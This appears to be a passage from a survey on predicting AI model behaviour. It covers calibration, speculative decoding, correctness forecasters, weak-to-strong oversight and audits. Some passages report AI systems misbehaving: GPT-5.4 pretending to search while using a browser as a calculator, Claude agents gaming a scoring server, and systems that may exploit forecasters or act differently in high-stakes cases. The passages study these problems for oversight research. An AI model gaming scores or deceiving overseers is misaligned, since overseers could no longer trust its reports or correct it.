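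Across the three releases, OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but anyone who knew the previous model's rates could also get a high correlation, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others. In the registered test, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. The simulation was better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average, by a logarithmic score. The March forecasts had also failed this test.

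Williams and colleagues emphasise behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation had the smaller error for 8 of 11 of these. Over the three releases, it also correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes in disallowed content, compared with 7 for a test built from difficult prompts. But a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, and the result is weaker when behaviours are selected by their forecast change instead. The April forecasts implied a change of at least 1.5-fold from GPT-5.2's measured rates for eight behaviours, and only five of these moved in the predicted direction. Comparing two simulated rates, as Williams and colleagues did in their direction test, may remove some of the simulation's bias.

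The forecasts were also more often too low than too high, which matters for safety. Of the 20 forecasts, 12 were too low and 7 too high, and all five that missed by more than a factor of two were too low. OpenAI adds that the method can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

### Judging calibration from a few forecasts

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes that developers show how well they understand a new model by predicting evaluation results before running them. To measure calibration, the predictions must include probabilities or intervals. If a developer predicts only that the loss will be 2.252, we can measure the error but not whether the developer was overconfident, because the forecast doesn't include a level of confidence.

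Even when forecasts include intervals, a few of them give little evidence of calibration. Suppose a laboratory's 90% intervals contain the outcome only 70% of the time. The laboratory still has a 17% chance of getting five out of five right, and that chance falls below 5% only at nine in a row. But a calibrated laboratory would get nine in a row right only 39% of the time. If a laboratory does one large training run a year, a decade of forecasts might not be enough to show whether its intervals are calibrated.

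Forecasts of different quantities for the same model are not fully independent tests, because their errors have common causes. For example, an unrealistic simulation can distort most of the 20 behaviour rates at once.

Pooling forecasts from several laboratories would give more evidence. For each forecast, an evaluator could record the percentile of the forecast distribution at which the outcome fell. If the forecasts are calibrated, these percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100, and too many near the ends indicate overconfidence. The pool would have to include every registered forecast, since laboratories have more reason to publicise their successes. Because pooling measures average calibration, it could hide the fact that one laboratory is too confident and another too cautious.

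A laboratory can test its forecasts' informativeness sooner than their calibration. A logarithmic score can compare each forecast distribution with a simple baseline, such as the previous model's rate with an interval based on past changes. If an outcome occurs to which the laboratory gave 1% and the baseline gave 20%, the laboratory loses ln 20 ≈ 3.0 points relative to the baseline on that forecast. It would need about seven forecasts that each give the actual outcome 1.5 times the baseline's probability to make up the loss.

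## Language models predicting other models' answers

Researchers can check a small language model's predictions of a large model's text at every token, much sooner than they can check forecasts of large training runs. Developers already use such predictions to make large models faster. The predictions are often right for the next few tokens but rarely for a long passage. Forecasts of whether an answer will be correct are less detailed, but they generalize better to models the forecaster wasn't trained on.

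### Speculative decoding

A language model normally needs a pass through all its layers to write each token. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced a way to get several tokens from one pass of a large model. Let p(x) be the probability that the large target model gives to token x, and let q(x) be the probability that a small draft model gives to it.

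1. The draft model writes the next few tokens, picking each at random according to q.
2. The target calculates p at all of those positions in a single pass.
3. Going from left to right, the system accepts each drafted token with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement token with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token from the target.

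The chance of accepting a drafted token is the overlap of the two distributions:

Σ q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = Σ min(p(x), q(x)).

Suppose the target gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the draft model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The overlap is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. If the acceptance rate α is the same at every position, the system keeps the kth drafted token with probability αᵏ, because it must also have accepted all the earlier ones. With γ drafted tokens, and counting the one that the target always supplies, the expected number of tokens per pass is

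1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1))/(1 − α).

For α = 0.8 and four drafted tokens, that is about 3.4.

Speculative decoding saves time but increases computation. The target model computes five positions to produce an average of 3.4 tokens, which is about 49% more work per token than usual, and the draft model adds its own work. The method is faster because a large model spends much of its time reading its weights from memory, and it reads them once for all five positions. Speculative decoding therefore fails the requirement of using less computation.

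A more accurate draft model can also give a smaller speedup. On English-to-German translation with an 11-billion-parameter target, Leviathan and colleagues got an acceptance rate of 0.62 from a draft model with 77 million parameters and 0.71 from one with 800 million. The smaller one made the system 2.6 times as fast as the target alone, and the larger one only 1.4 times, because it took longer to generate each draft. They also got an acceptance rate of 0.07 from a draft model that ignores the context and predicts each token with a probability equal to its overall frequency, the counterpart of always forecasting the base rate.

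### Why the draft model need not be calibrated

Speculative decoding produces text with exactly the target's probabilities, however bad the draft model is. In the example, the system drafts the first token half the time and always accepts it, which contributes 0.5. It rejects a draft 20% of the time and always replaces it with the first token, because that is the only token with a higher probability under the target than under the draft model. The first token's total probability is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, which matches the target. In general, accepted drafts produce token x with probability min(p(x), q(x)), and replacements add the remaining p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)).

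A miscalibrated draft model therefore slows generation, but the text still follows the target's distribution. If the draft model were overconfident and gave the three tokens probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the overlap would fall to 0.72 and the yield to about 2.9 tokens per pass.

This depends on the replacement rule. According to *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026), many systems use a shortcut that draws the replacement from p itself, which is only approximately correct. In the example, the shortcut would produce the three tokens with probabilities 0.64, 0.24 and 0.12. The first token would appear too rarely because the draft model underestimates it.

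### Acceptance rates in recent systems

Developers usually report the average number of tokens per pass. The last column below gives the constant acceptance rate that would produce each average, assuming the average includes the token supplied by the target.

| Target | Tokens drafted | Tokens per pass | Equivalent constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7 | 2.70 | 64% |
| Qwen3-Next | 7 | 3.33 | 72% |
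| Nemotron 3 Super | 7 | 3.45 | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 2.55 | 66% |
| GLM-5 | 4 | 2.76 | 70% |

The first three rows come from NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which used a public benchmark. The other two come from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University's *GLM-5* (2026), which used private prompts, so the two sets of rows aren't comparable.

The draft models for Nemotron and GLM-5 are small extra layers that the developers trained together with the target. They are white-box forecasters because they start from the target's internal state. A separate small model does worse. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports an average acceptance rate of about 54% for a 1-billion-parameter model drafting for a 7-billion-parameter one.

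Acceptance also depends on the kind of text. Nemotron averaged 3.73 tokens per pass on maths but 2.82 on roleplay, where many continuations are equally good. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) found a larger gap for a drafting method called DFlash, with 8.05 tokens per pass on school maths problems and 3.27 on general instructions. But maths isn't always easier to draft. For the pair with 1 and 7 billion parameters, acceptance was slightly higher on chat (57%) than on maths (52%).

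The acceptance rate varies widely within a text. For that pair, the acceptance probability of individual tokens had a standard deviation of about 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a quantity between 0 and 1 with that average, so most tokens must have been almost certain either to pass or to fail. The rate also falls with each position in the draft, partly because the draft model is building on its own guesses. *Factorization-Guided Training and Inference for Diffusion-Drafted Speculative Decoding* (2026) gives the formula for varying rates, which adds up the products a₁, a₁a₂, a₁a₂a₃ and so on, where aₖ is the chance of accepting the kth token after accepting those before it. Rates of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% give 3.4 tokens per pass, but a constant 75% gives only 3.1, because an early rejection discards all the draft tokens after it.

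### Long answers without a check

To save the target's computation, the forecaster would have to write the whole answer without any checks. At a constant acceptance rate of 80%, the chance of 20 drafted tokens passing in a row is about 1%.

A model also tends to drift when it continues from its own output. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared models' uncertainty about each next token of their own text with their loss on human text. The two should match in a calibrated model, but the models' uncertainty grew as they wrote, while their loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. A rare token can throw a model off course because the model then has to continue from unfamiliar text.

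Cao and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For prose, the error shrank so slowly with size that reducing it tenfold would take something like a ten-billion-fold increase in scale. It shrank faster for code. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, reduces the drift but can make the model too certain, and it raises the loss on human text. The study was about models that imitate people, but the same problem could arise when a small model imitates a large one.

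The exact wording may not matter, however, because a forecaster could get every sentence slightly wrong and still predict the target's final answer. In most other research in this area, forecasters therefore predict a property of the answer, such as whether it is correct.

### Predicting whether an answer is right

In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2026, first released in September 2025), Xiao, Patil and colleagues trained one model to judge the answers of many others. They collected answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test, from eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Another model marked each answer against the correct one. They then trained Qwen3-8B on the question, the name of the model that answered, its full answer and the mark. The forecast is the probability the trained model gives to "yes" when asked whether an answer is correct.

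The table shows results for answers by Gemma3-27B, which was right on 78.8% of the questions. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The values in the first row follow from the definitions.

| Forecaster | Forecasts on the correct side of 50% | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 78.8% | 78.8% | 0 | 0.50 |
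| Qwen3-32B | 80.7% | 0.166 | 0.725 |
| Qwen3-32B, shown past examples | 83.3% | 0.119 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on Gemma's answers | 79.6% | 0.037 | 0.811 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on eight models' answers | 83.6% | 0.029 | 0.865 |

The larger Qwen3-32B had no special training. For each new answer, it received the five most similar past answers by Gemma, with their marks, and reasoned before stating a probability. It almost matched the accuracy of the best trained model, but its probabilities were much less reliable. The same was true for answers by Llama3.1-8B, where the larger model had an ECE of 0.103 and the trained one 0.023. Recalibrating the larger model's forecasts without reordering them could lower its ECE but not raise its AUROC. The larger model also took about 20 times as long per answer.

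Xiao and colleagues trained versions of the forecaster with parts of the input missing to find out which parts made it accurate. The question, the chosen option and the wording of the full answer all helped. The question indicates whether models tend to fail on its subject. The forecaster can compare the chosen option with its own answer, so part of its skill comes from solving the problem.

In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) used the target's written reasoning as well. They started with a rough confidence score for each answer by Qwen3-8B and corrected it by multicalibration, which makes forecasts match observed frequencies within many overlapping groups. They defined some groups by topic and others by a language model's answers to fixed questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty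 or revised an earlier claim.

Correcting confidence by topic can miss differences between answers on the same topic. In one example, about 75% of computer-security answers with a topic-corrected confidence of 70% to 80% were right, so the forecasts looked calibrated. But only 50% were right when the reasoning had considered several plausible options, compared with 91% of the rest. Giving each group its own probability would reduce the average squared error from 0.19 to 0.15, although the example includes only about 87 answers. This correction adds resolution because the reasoning provides new information about each case.

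The table shows Brier scores on new questions from four benchmarks:

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups improved the scores by 4.5% to 15.0%. On PopQA, which asks about obscure facts, most of the improvement came from topics.

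Both methods need an answer that the target has already written, so they can't replace running the target, but they can help a user decide when to defer to a stronger model or a person. At an error rate of 5%, using the model trained by Xiao and colleagues to choose which answers to accept gave 30.0% more coverage than using Llama3-70B's confidence in its own answers.

### Forecasts made before the answer is written

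Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained a probe, a linear classifier, to predict which answer Llama3.1-8B would give after writing out its reasoning. The probe used the model's internal activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. If the probe's confidence was above a threshold, the system returned the predicted answer and skipped the reasoning. Otherwise the model continued as usual.

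Across 27 text-classification datasets, this form of deferral cut the number of passes through the model by 65% on average. Accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points on any dataset and rose slightly on average. It held up partly because the probe tended to mispredict the model's answer on questions the model would have got wrong, so the probe's prediction was sometimes the correct answer.

Ashok and May chose the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of the accepted predictions were right on a validation set. They describe the thresholds as conformal, but the guarantee is weaker than that term suggests. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage over all cases, not over just those a system accepts, and picking the lowest threshold that passes favours thresholds that passed by luck. When the probes predicted whether the model would follow a required output format, accuracy was as low as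 84% on one dataset.

Probes could also predict refusals. On a set of harmful and harmless requests, they made confident predictions in 83% of cases, and more than 90% of those predictions were right. They did worse on longer outputs and failed to predict whether an answer would be wrong. The model's internal state contains information about what it will write, but whether that is true depends on facts the model may lack.

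An agent can learn from experience which tasks it tends to fail. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model play ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. At every step, the model stated the probability that it would eventually complete the task. Its training included a reward that scored these probabilities with a version of the Brier score.

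Training reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, but most of this improvement came from learning the base rate. The untrained agent's average confidence was 47.5%, while only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, since failed attempts go on for longer. After training, the Brier score was 0.044 to 0.054, compared with 0.054 for always stating 5.7%.

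The forecasts were more informative early in a task, when an agent could still ask for help. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent had learned to recognise tasks it usually fails, but it did not become detectably better at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. A second agent, trained on a different text game, did improve at this in the first few steps.

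### Whether a model predicts itself best

If a model has special access to its own behaviour, a developer should ask that model, rather than a cheaper one, to predict its answers. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested for such access by training two models on the same facts about one of them. The models had to give a property of a hypothetical answer, such as its second letter or whether it would be an even number, without writing out any reasoning.

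| Target | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o was the stronger model overall but predicted Llama's answers less accurately than Llama itself did. More training examples didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

The self-predictions were also better calibrated. When a model gives different answers on different tries, calibrated predictions of its answers vary in the same proportions. On one task, the average gap between the predicted and actual proportions was 8.7 when a model predicted itself and 21.3 when the other model predicted it. The better calibration is surprising because the training examples contained only each model's most likely answer. The effect was weaker for Llama on other properties.

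Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its answer internally and then reads off the property. If so, self-prediction amounts to running the target model, and it takes about as much computation as having the model write a short answer. Self-prediction would have been most useful for long answers, but the models predicted properties of those answers, such as the name of the main character in a story, no better than always guessing the most common outcome.

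Models' advantage in predicting themselves disappears for some other kinds of behaviour. Binder and colleagues found that Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change an answer under pressure from the user, while GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. Xiao and colleagues question the advantage more broadly. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly, and the two reached 77.6% and 78.2% accuracy. But Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done just as well. The similar scores are therefore only weak evidence that Llama lacks self-knowledge.

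When the forecasters could also see the answers, Qwen predicted whether Llama was correct more accurately than Llama did, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly. These results are compatible with the original experiment, since a model may be better than other models at predicting what it would write without being better at predicting whether that is true.

### Changing the target model

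A forecaster that predicts a model's exact answers depends heavily on that model. A probe reads one model's internal activations, so a new model needs a new probe, though fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough to train one. The extra layers that draft text for Nemotron or GLM-5 are part of those models. In speculative decoding, the target model checks the draft, so a mismatch between the draft model and a new target lowers the acceptance rate but leaves the output correct. Without such a check, the mismatch would go unnoticed.

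When a model's behaviour changes, its predictions of its own behaviour partly change too, because the same model produces both. Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A separate model trained on GPT-4o's old answers would have had no information about the change.

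A draft model's acceptance rate reflects both how well it imitates the target's style and how well it predicts the target's answers. Suppose an answer has 99 tokens of explanation followed by the letter of the chosen option. A draft model with an acceptance rate of 85% on the explanation and only 25% on the letter would still average 84%, despite predicting the target's choice poorly. Since styles differ between models, a draft model that closely imitates one target's style is unlikely to match another's.

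Forecasts of correctness transferred best. Xiao and colleagues tested their model on answers by two models that were not in its training data, and compared it with forecasters trained specifically on each of them:

| Target | Forecaster | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Trained on eight other models | 0.017 | 0.876 |
| Phi-3-mini | Trained on Phi-3-mini | 0.026 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3-32B | Trained on eight other models | 0.029 | 0.877 |
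| Qwen3-32B | Trained on Qwen3-32B | 0.022 | 0.876 |

Models tend to find the same questions hard, and a forecaster that knows the right answer can grade any model's answer. Its knowledge of the particular target model matters less. In versions that saw only the question and the chosen option, removing the target's name lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%. The wording of an answer is probably a less reliable clue when the target is a new model. That model might express the same confidence whether it is right or wrong, which would mislead a forecaster that had learned to trust confident wording.

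Forecasting transferred less well to new questions than to new models. When Xiao and colleagues moved their forecaster from MMLU to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options, it ranked answers as well as a forecaster trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.90 for both. But its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the one trained on TriviaQA. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 marked answers, reduced its ECE to 0.031.

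## Weaker overseers anticipating stronger systems

A forecaster that can solve a problem itself can often tell whether another model's answer is right. A weaker overseer, whether a person or a smaller model, often can't solve the problem, but may still be able to predict how a stronger system's work will turn out by knowing the system's goal or having a record of past results. Both kinds of information can mislead the overseer, who may not notice.

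### Predicting results without predicting actions

Anyone who could predict every move of a strong chess program could play as well as the program by making those moves. A weak player can't do this, but can still be almost certain of losing. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains this combination of unpredictable moves and a predictable result. The idea comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a passenger who can't predict which turns a friend will take while driving to the airport, but is confident that they will get there.

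The weak player's forecasts of moves can be calibrated. If there are 20 legal moves and the player gives each one 5%, exactly one of the 20 will be played. But these forecasts have no resolution, so they don't help the player choose a reply.

Arbital compares IBM's chess computer Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the weak player's own probabilities for Deep Blue's move. The player's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the forecast of the result is very different. If A is the program's move, the probability that it wins is

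P(win) = Σ P(A = a) · P(win | A = a).

Suppose exactly one of 20 legal moves wins, the player can't tell which, and Deep Blue finds it 95% of the time. Any move Deep Blue makes then has a 95% chance of being the winning one, so the sum is 20 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 95%. A move by RandomBlue has only a 5% chance, so the sum is 5%. The sums differ because only Deep Blue's choice of a move is evidence that the move is good. A surprising move should therefore make the player more pessimistic if Deep Blue made it and more optimistic if RandomBlue did.

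Chess ratings are calculated only from past results, with no information about moves, so someone who doesn't know the rules of chess could use them to forecast results. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a win. The expected score is 91% for a lead of 400 points and 99% for a lead of 800.

Without such a record, the forecast depends on knowing what the system is trying to do. If Deep Blue were trying to lose, its skill would make a win very unlikely. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 90% chance that a system has the intended goal, and that the intended result is 99% likely if it does and 1% likely if it doesn't. The forecast is then 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 89%. Greater ability can't raise the forecast above 90%, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about the goal.

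Arbital suggests inferring a system's goal from the results of its past actions, but this can't distinguish between goals that have so far led to the same actions. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that anyone who approves the design of a more capable successor has to do so without knowing the successor's exact outputs.

### What people expect a model to get right

People often decide which tasks to give a language model after seeing only a few of its answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from such answers. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate.

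A more capable model can perform worse in practice if its abilities don't follow the pattern people expect. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. A user might give the first model only arithmetic questions, and it would get them all right. If the same user trusts the second model with all three subjects and asks equal numbers of questions in each, it will get a third of them wrong.

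Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate people's revised estimates, then used it to compare eight real models. A model scores higher when confidence is high in its right answers and low in its wrong ones. For users who rely on a model whenever they are at least 50% confident, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569, and the much smaller Alpaca scored worst, at 0.466. For users who require 99% confidence, wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones, and GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, while Alpaca scored best, at 0.392.

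Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. The ranking of models at the 99% threshold is weak evidence, because the scores are close and come from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. But at that threshold, a model's score is roughly the average chance of failure that people would assign to the questions it got wrong. All eight scores therefore imply that people would give the models about a 60% chance of success on questions the models went on to fail.

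Another approach is to predict a slow, careful judgment from quick ones. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018), participants gave probabilities for statements such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg". They answered within 15 seconds, then could revise during the next minute and again during the three minutes after that. Other participants judged political statements and could search the web.

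The best algorithm predicted the slow judgments on the estimation questions with a mean squared error of 0.098, compared with 0.138 for always predicting 50%. When the training data contained few slow judgments, the best error was 0.112. For political statements, the corresponding errors were 0.123 and 0.127, compared with 0.137 for always predicting 50%.

Evans and colleagues warn that their dataset has serious flaws. Extra time changed people's answers less than the researchers had hoped, and they found it hard to distinguish real differences between participants from noise. For most test judgments, they removed the same person's quick answer from the training data, so the algorithms relied mainly on other people's answers. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how well a person's first impression predicts their considered view.

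### Whether explanations help

A system's explanation of an answer should help an observer predict the system's answers to similar questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) tested this on 18 language models. For example, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. Five other models then predicted its judgment of a patient who differed in one or two details. Some of the 18, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were more capable than the models predicting them.

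Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. Most of this benefit didn't depend on which model wrote the explanation. The Claude models' own explanations produced 30.2% of the possible improvement, and explanations by unrelated models that had given the same answer produced 28.0%. The differences were similarly small for the other model families.

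For each model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men.

Explanations may raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that chance could easily produce with about 700 predictions. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. This suggests the explanations made people overconfident, although the scale doesn't translate directly into probabilities.

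The models in these tests had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether explanations would still help if a model were trying to hide its reasoning.

### Training a stronger model on a weaker model's answers

Instead of predicting a stronger system, an overseer can try to train it to do what the overseer wants. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by using small models in place of human overseers:

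1. Train a weak model on correct answers, then have it label new questions.
2. Train a strong model on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find out how well it can do.

They measured the share of the performance gap that the weak labels recovered:

(strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct answers − weak model).

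Suppose a weak model is 60% accurate, a strong model trained on the weak model's labels is 75% accurate, and the same strong model trained on correct labels is 90% accurate. The strong model trained on weak labels has then recovered 15 of the 30 percentage points, or 50% of the gap. When a model at the level of GPT-2 labelled the data for GPT-4, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when training also encouraged it to be confident in its predictions. Results were much worse for reward modelling, which means predicting which chatbot replies people will prefer.

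When a strong model learns to outperform its weaker teacher, it becomes harder for the teacher to predict. If the teacher answers 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and the strong model answers 75% correctly, the two must disagree on at least 15% of the questions. The teacher can't tell which disagreements are improvements and which are new mistakes.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may not carry over to people supervising superhuman models. Their strong models were trained on text written by people, which already included human-level work on these tasks, but examples of superhuman work may not exist. A future model may also predict human errors so well that it learns to reproduce them.

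Later work studies which errors the student picks up. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues that an overseer should choose teachers by what the student inherits from them rather than by their accuracy. A theoretical analysis, *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), shows that the student may gain nothing, even with unlimited data, if a misleading pattern appears at different rates in the teacher's and student's training data. *Trust Functions* (2026) tries to filter out bad labels by using a model's internal activations to predict which labels are correct.

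A weak model's mistakes can also help an overseer anticipate a stronger model's. *CritICL* (2026) ranked types of mistake by how common they were in models of different sizes. The weak models' combined ranking correlated with a strong model's ranking at 0.91 in the Qwen family and 0.88 in the Llama family. An overseer can use the weak models' ranking to decide which kinds of mistake to look for, but not to predict how common they will be, because the exact frequencies changed with model size.

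### What a weaker reference model can correct

A weaker model can sometimes correct a stronger one's probabilities even when nobody knows the right answers. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a strong model forecasts 10% for half of the cases and 70% for the rest. A weaker model that is known to be calibrated forecasts 50% for every case. The event must therefore happen in half of all cases, but the strong model's forecasts average 40%, so it can't be calibrated.

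The method makes the smallest change that removes the contradiction, which here moves the strong model's forecasts to 20% and 80%. As long as the true frequencies in the two groups average 50%, this lowers the strong model's expected Brier score by 0.01, whatever the individual frequencies are. So a reference with no resolution can still correct the strong model's average.

The method can correct an error only if the error makes the strong model's forecasts inconsistent with the reference. If the strong model had forecast 10% and 90% when the true frequencies were 40% and 60%, its average would have been 50%, and the method would have changed nothing. Kong and colleagues prove that improvement can be guaranteed only when the two sets of forecasts can't both be calibrated.

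The tests covered three models with 8 billion parameters and used each model's version from before instruction tuning as the reference. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the tuned version of Llama 3.1 was right 71% of the time and the reference 65%. The correction cut the tuned version's expected calibration error from 0.253 to 0.134 and left its accuracy unchanged. Ordinary recalibration using the correct answers reduced the error to 0.036.

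The overseer still has to check that the reference is calibrated, which is hard without correct answers. The references in these tests were the same size as the models they corrected and only slightly less accurate. A much weaker reference might be calibrated on familiar questions but not on the difficult ones where the overseer most needs help.

### How a good record can stop holding

Developers update their systems, and a record of past behavior covers only the version that produced it. As described earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used a browser as a calculator while pretending to search about three times as often as GPT-5.2 did. An overseer who relied on the old rate would have underestimated the new one by a factor of about three.

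A record of past requests may contain none of the cases that matter most. If one request in 100,000 gives a system the chance to do serious damage, there is a 90% chance that a record of 10,000 requests contains no such case. Good results on routine requests may not carry over to such cases, especially if the system can recognise when the stakes are high and has a different goal from the one its overseer assumed.

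Training a system to get good scores from a forecaster can also make the forecaster unreliable. Suppose a forecaster approves all 900 harmless ways of doing a task and 10 of the 100 harmful ones. If the system picks among approved methods at random, only about 1.1% of its choices are harmful. But if those 10 harmful methods earn more reward, training may lead the system to use only them. The forecaster would then be wrong about every method the system uses, even though its judgment of each method hasn't changed. This resembles the optimiser's curse, with training as the selection process.

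Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated the scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth, and trained smaller reward models to predict those scores. When they optimised a language model's answers for the smaller models' scores, those scores kept rising, while the larger model's score rose at first and then fell.

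When they optimised by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest predicted score, the change in the true score followed the formula

d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how far the selected answers are from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance.

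Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a recent weak-to-strong experiment in which two researchers spent seven days on existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small Qwen models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, with access to a server that scored their attempts, and recovered 97%. But Anthropic found that the agents gamed the score in ways it had not anticipated. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production.

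### Deferral, internals and fresh audits

Deferral helps when the overseer knows it is unsure, but not when it is confidently wrong. In the study by Hong and Roth, people who deferred whenever their confidence was low would probably have deferred less often after reading explanations, even though their predictions had barely improved. Running the system also shows only what it does, so an overseer that can't judge the result has to defer to a more capable judge or to a slower review.

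Reading a system's internal activations might reveal changes that its past behaviour doesn't show. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools for this. A model was given a transcript of another model's behaviour and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change that behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to one in 30.

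None of the tools improved the predictions, even though the predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, was more capable than the models it was predicting. Similar tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a hidden behaviour into a model. Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. Heuristic estimators would instead derive a network's behaviour from its weights, but nobody has one that works on large trained models.

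A fresh audit runs the current system on random cases from its actual use and checks what happens. If the system fails with probability p in each case, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.1%, n must be large enough that a system with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass at most 5% of the time:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

About 3,000 cases without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. One failure in 3,000 raises the upper limit to about 0.16%, and getting it back to 0.1% takes about 4,700 cases in total, with no further failures. Ruling out a failure rate of p takes about 3/p cases without a failure, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million.

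A system has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably:

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 3,000 cases |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.05% | 22% |
| 0.01% | 74% |
| 0.001% | 97% |

A developer can defeat the audit by trying new versions until one passes. If 20 versions each have a failure rate of 0.1%, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The developer should therefore report every attempt and audit each new version on new cases.

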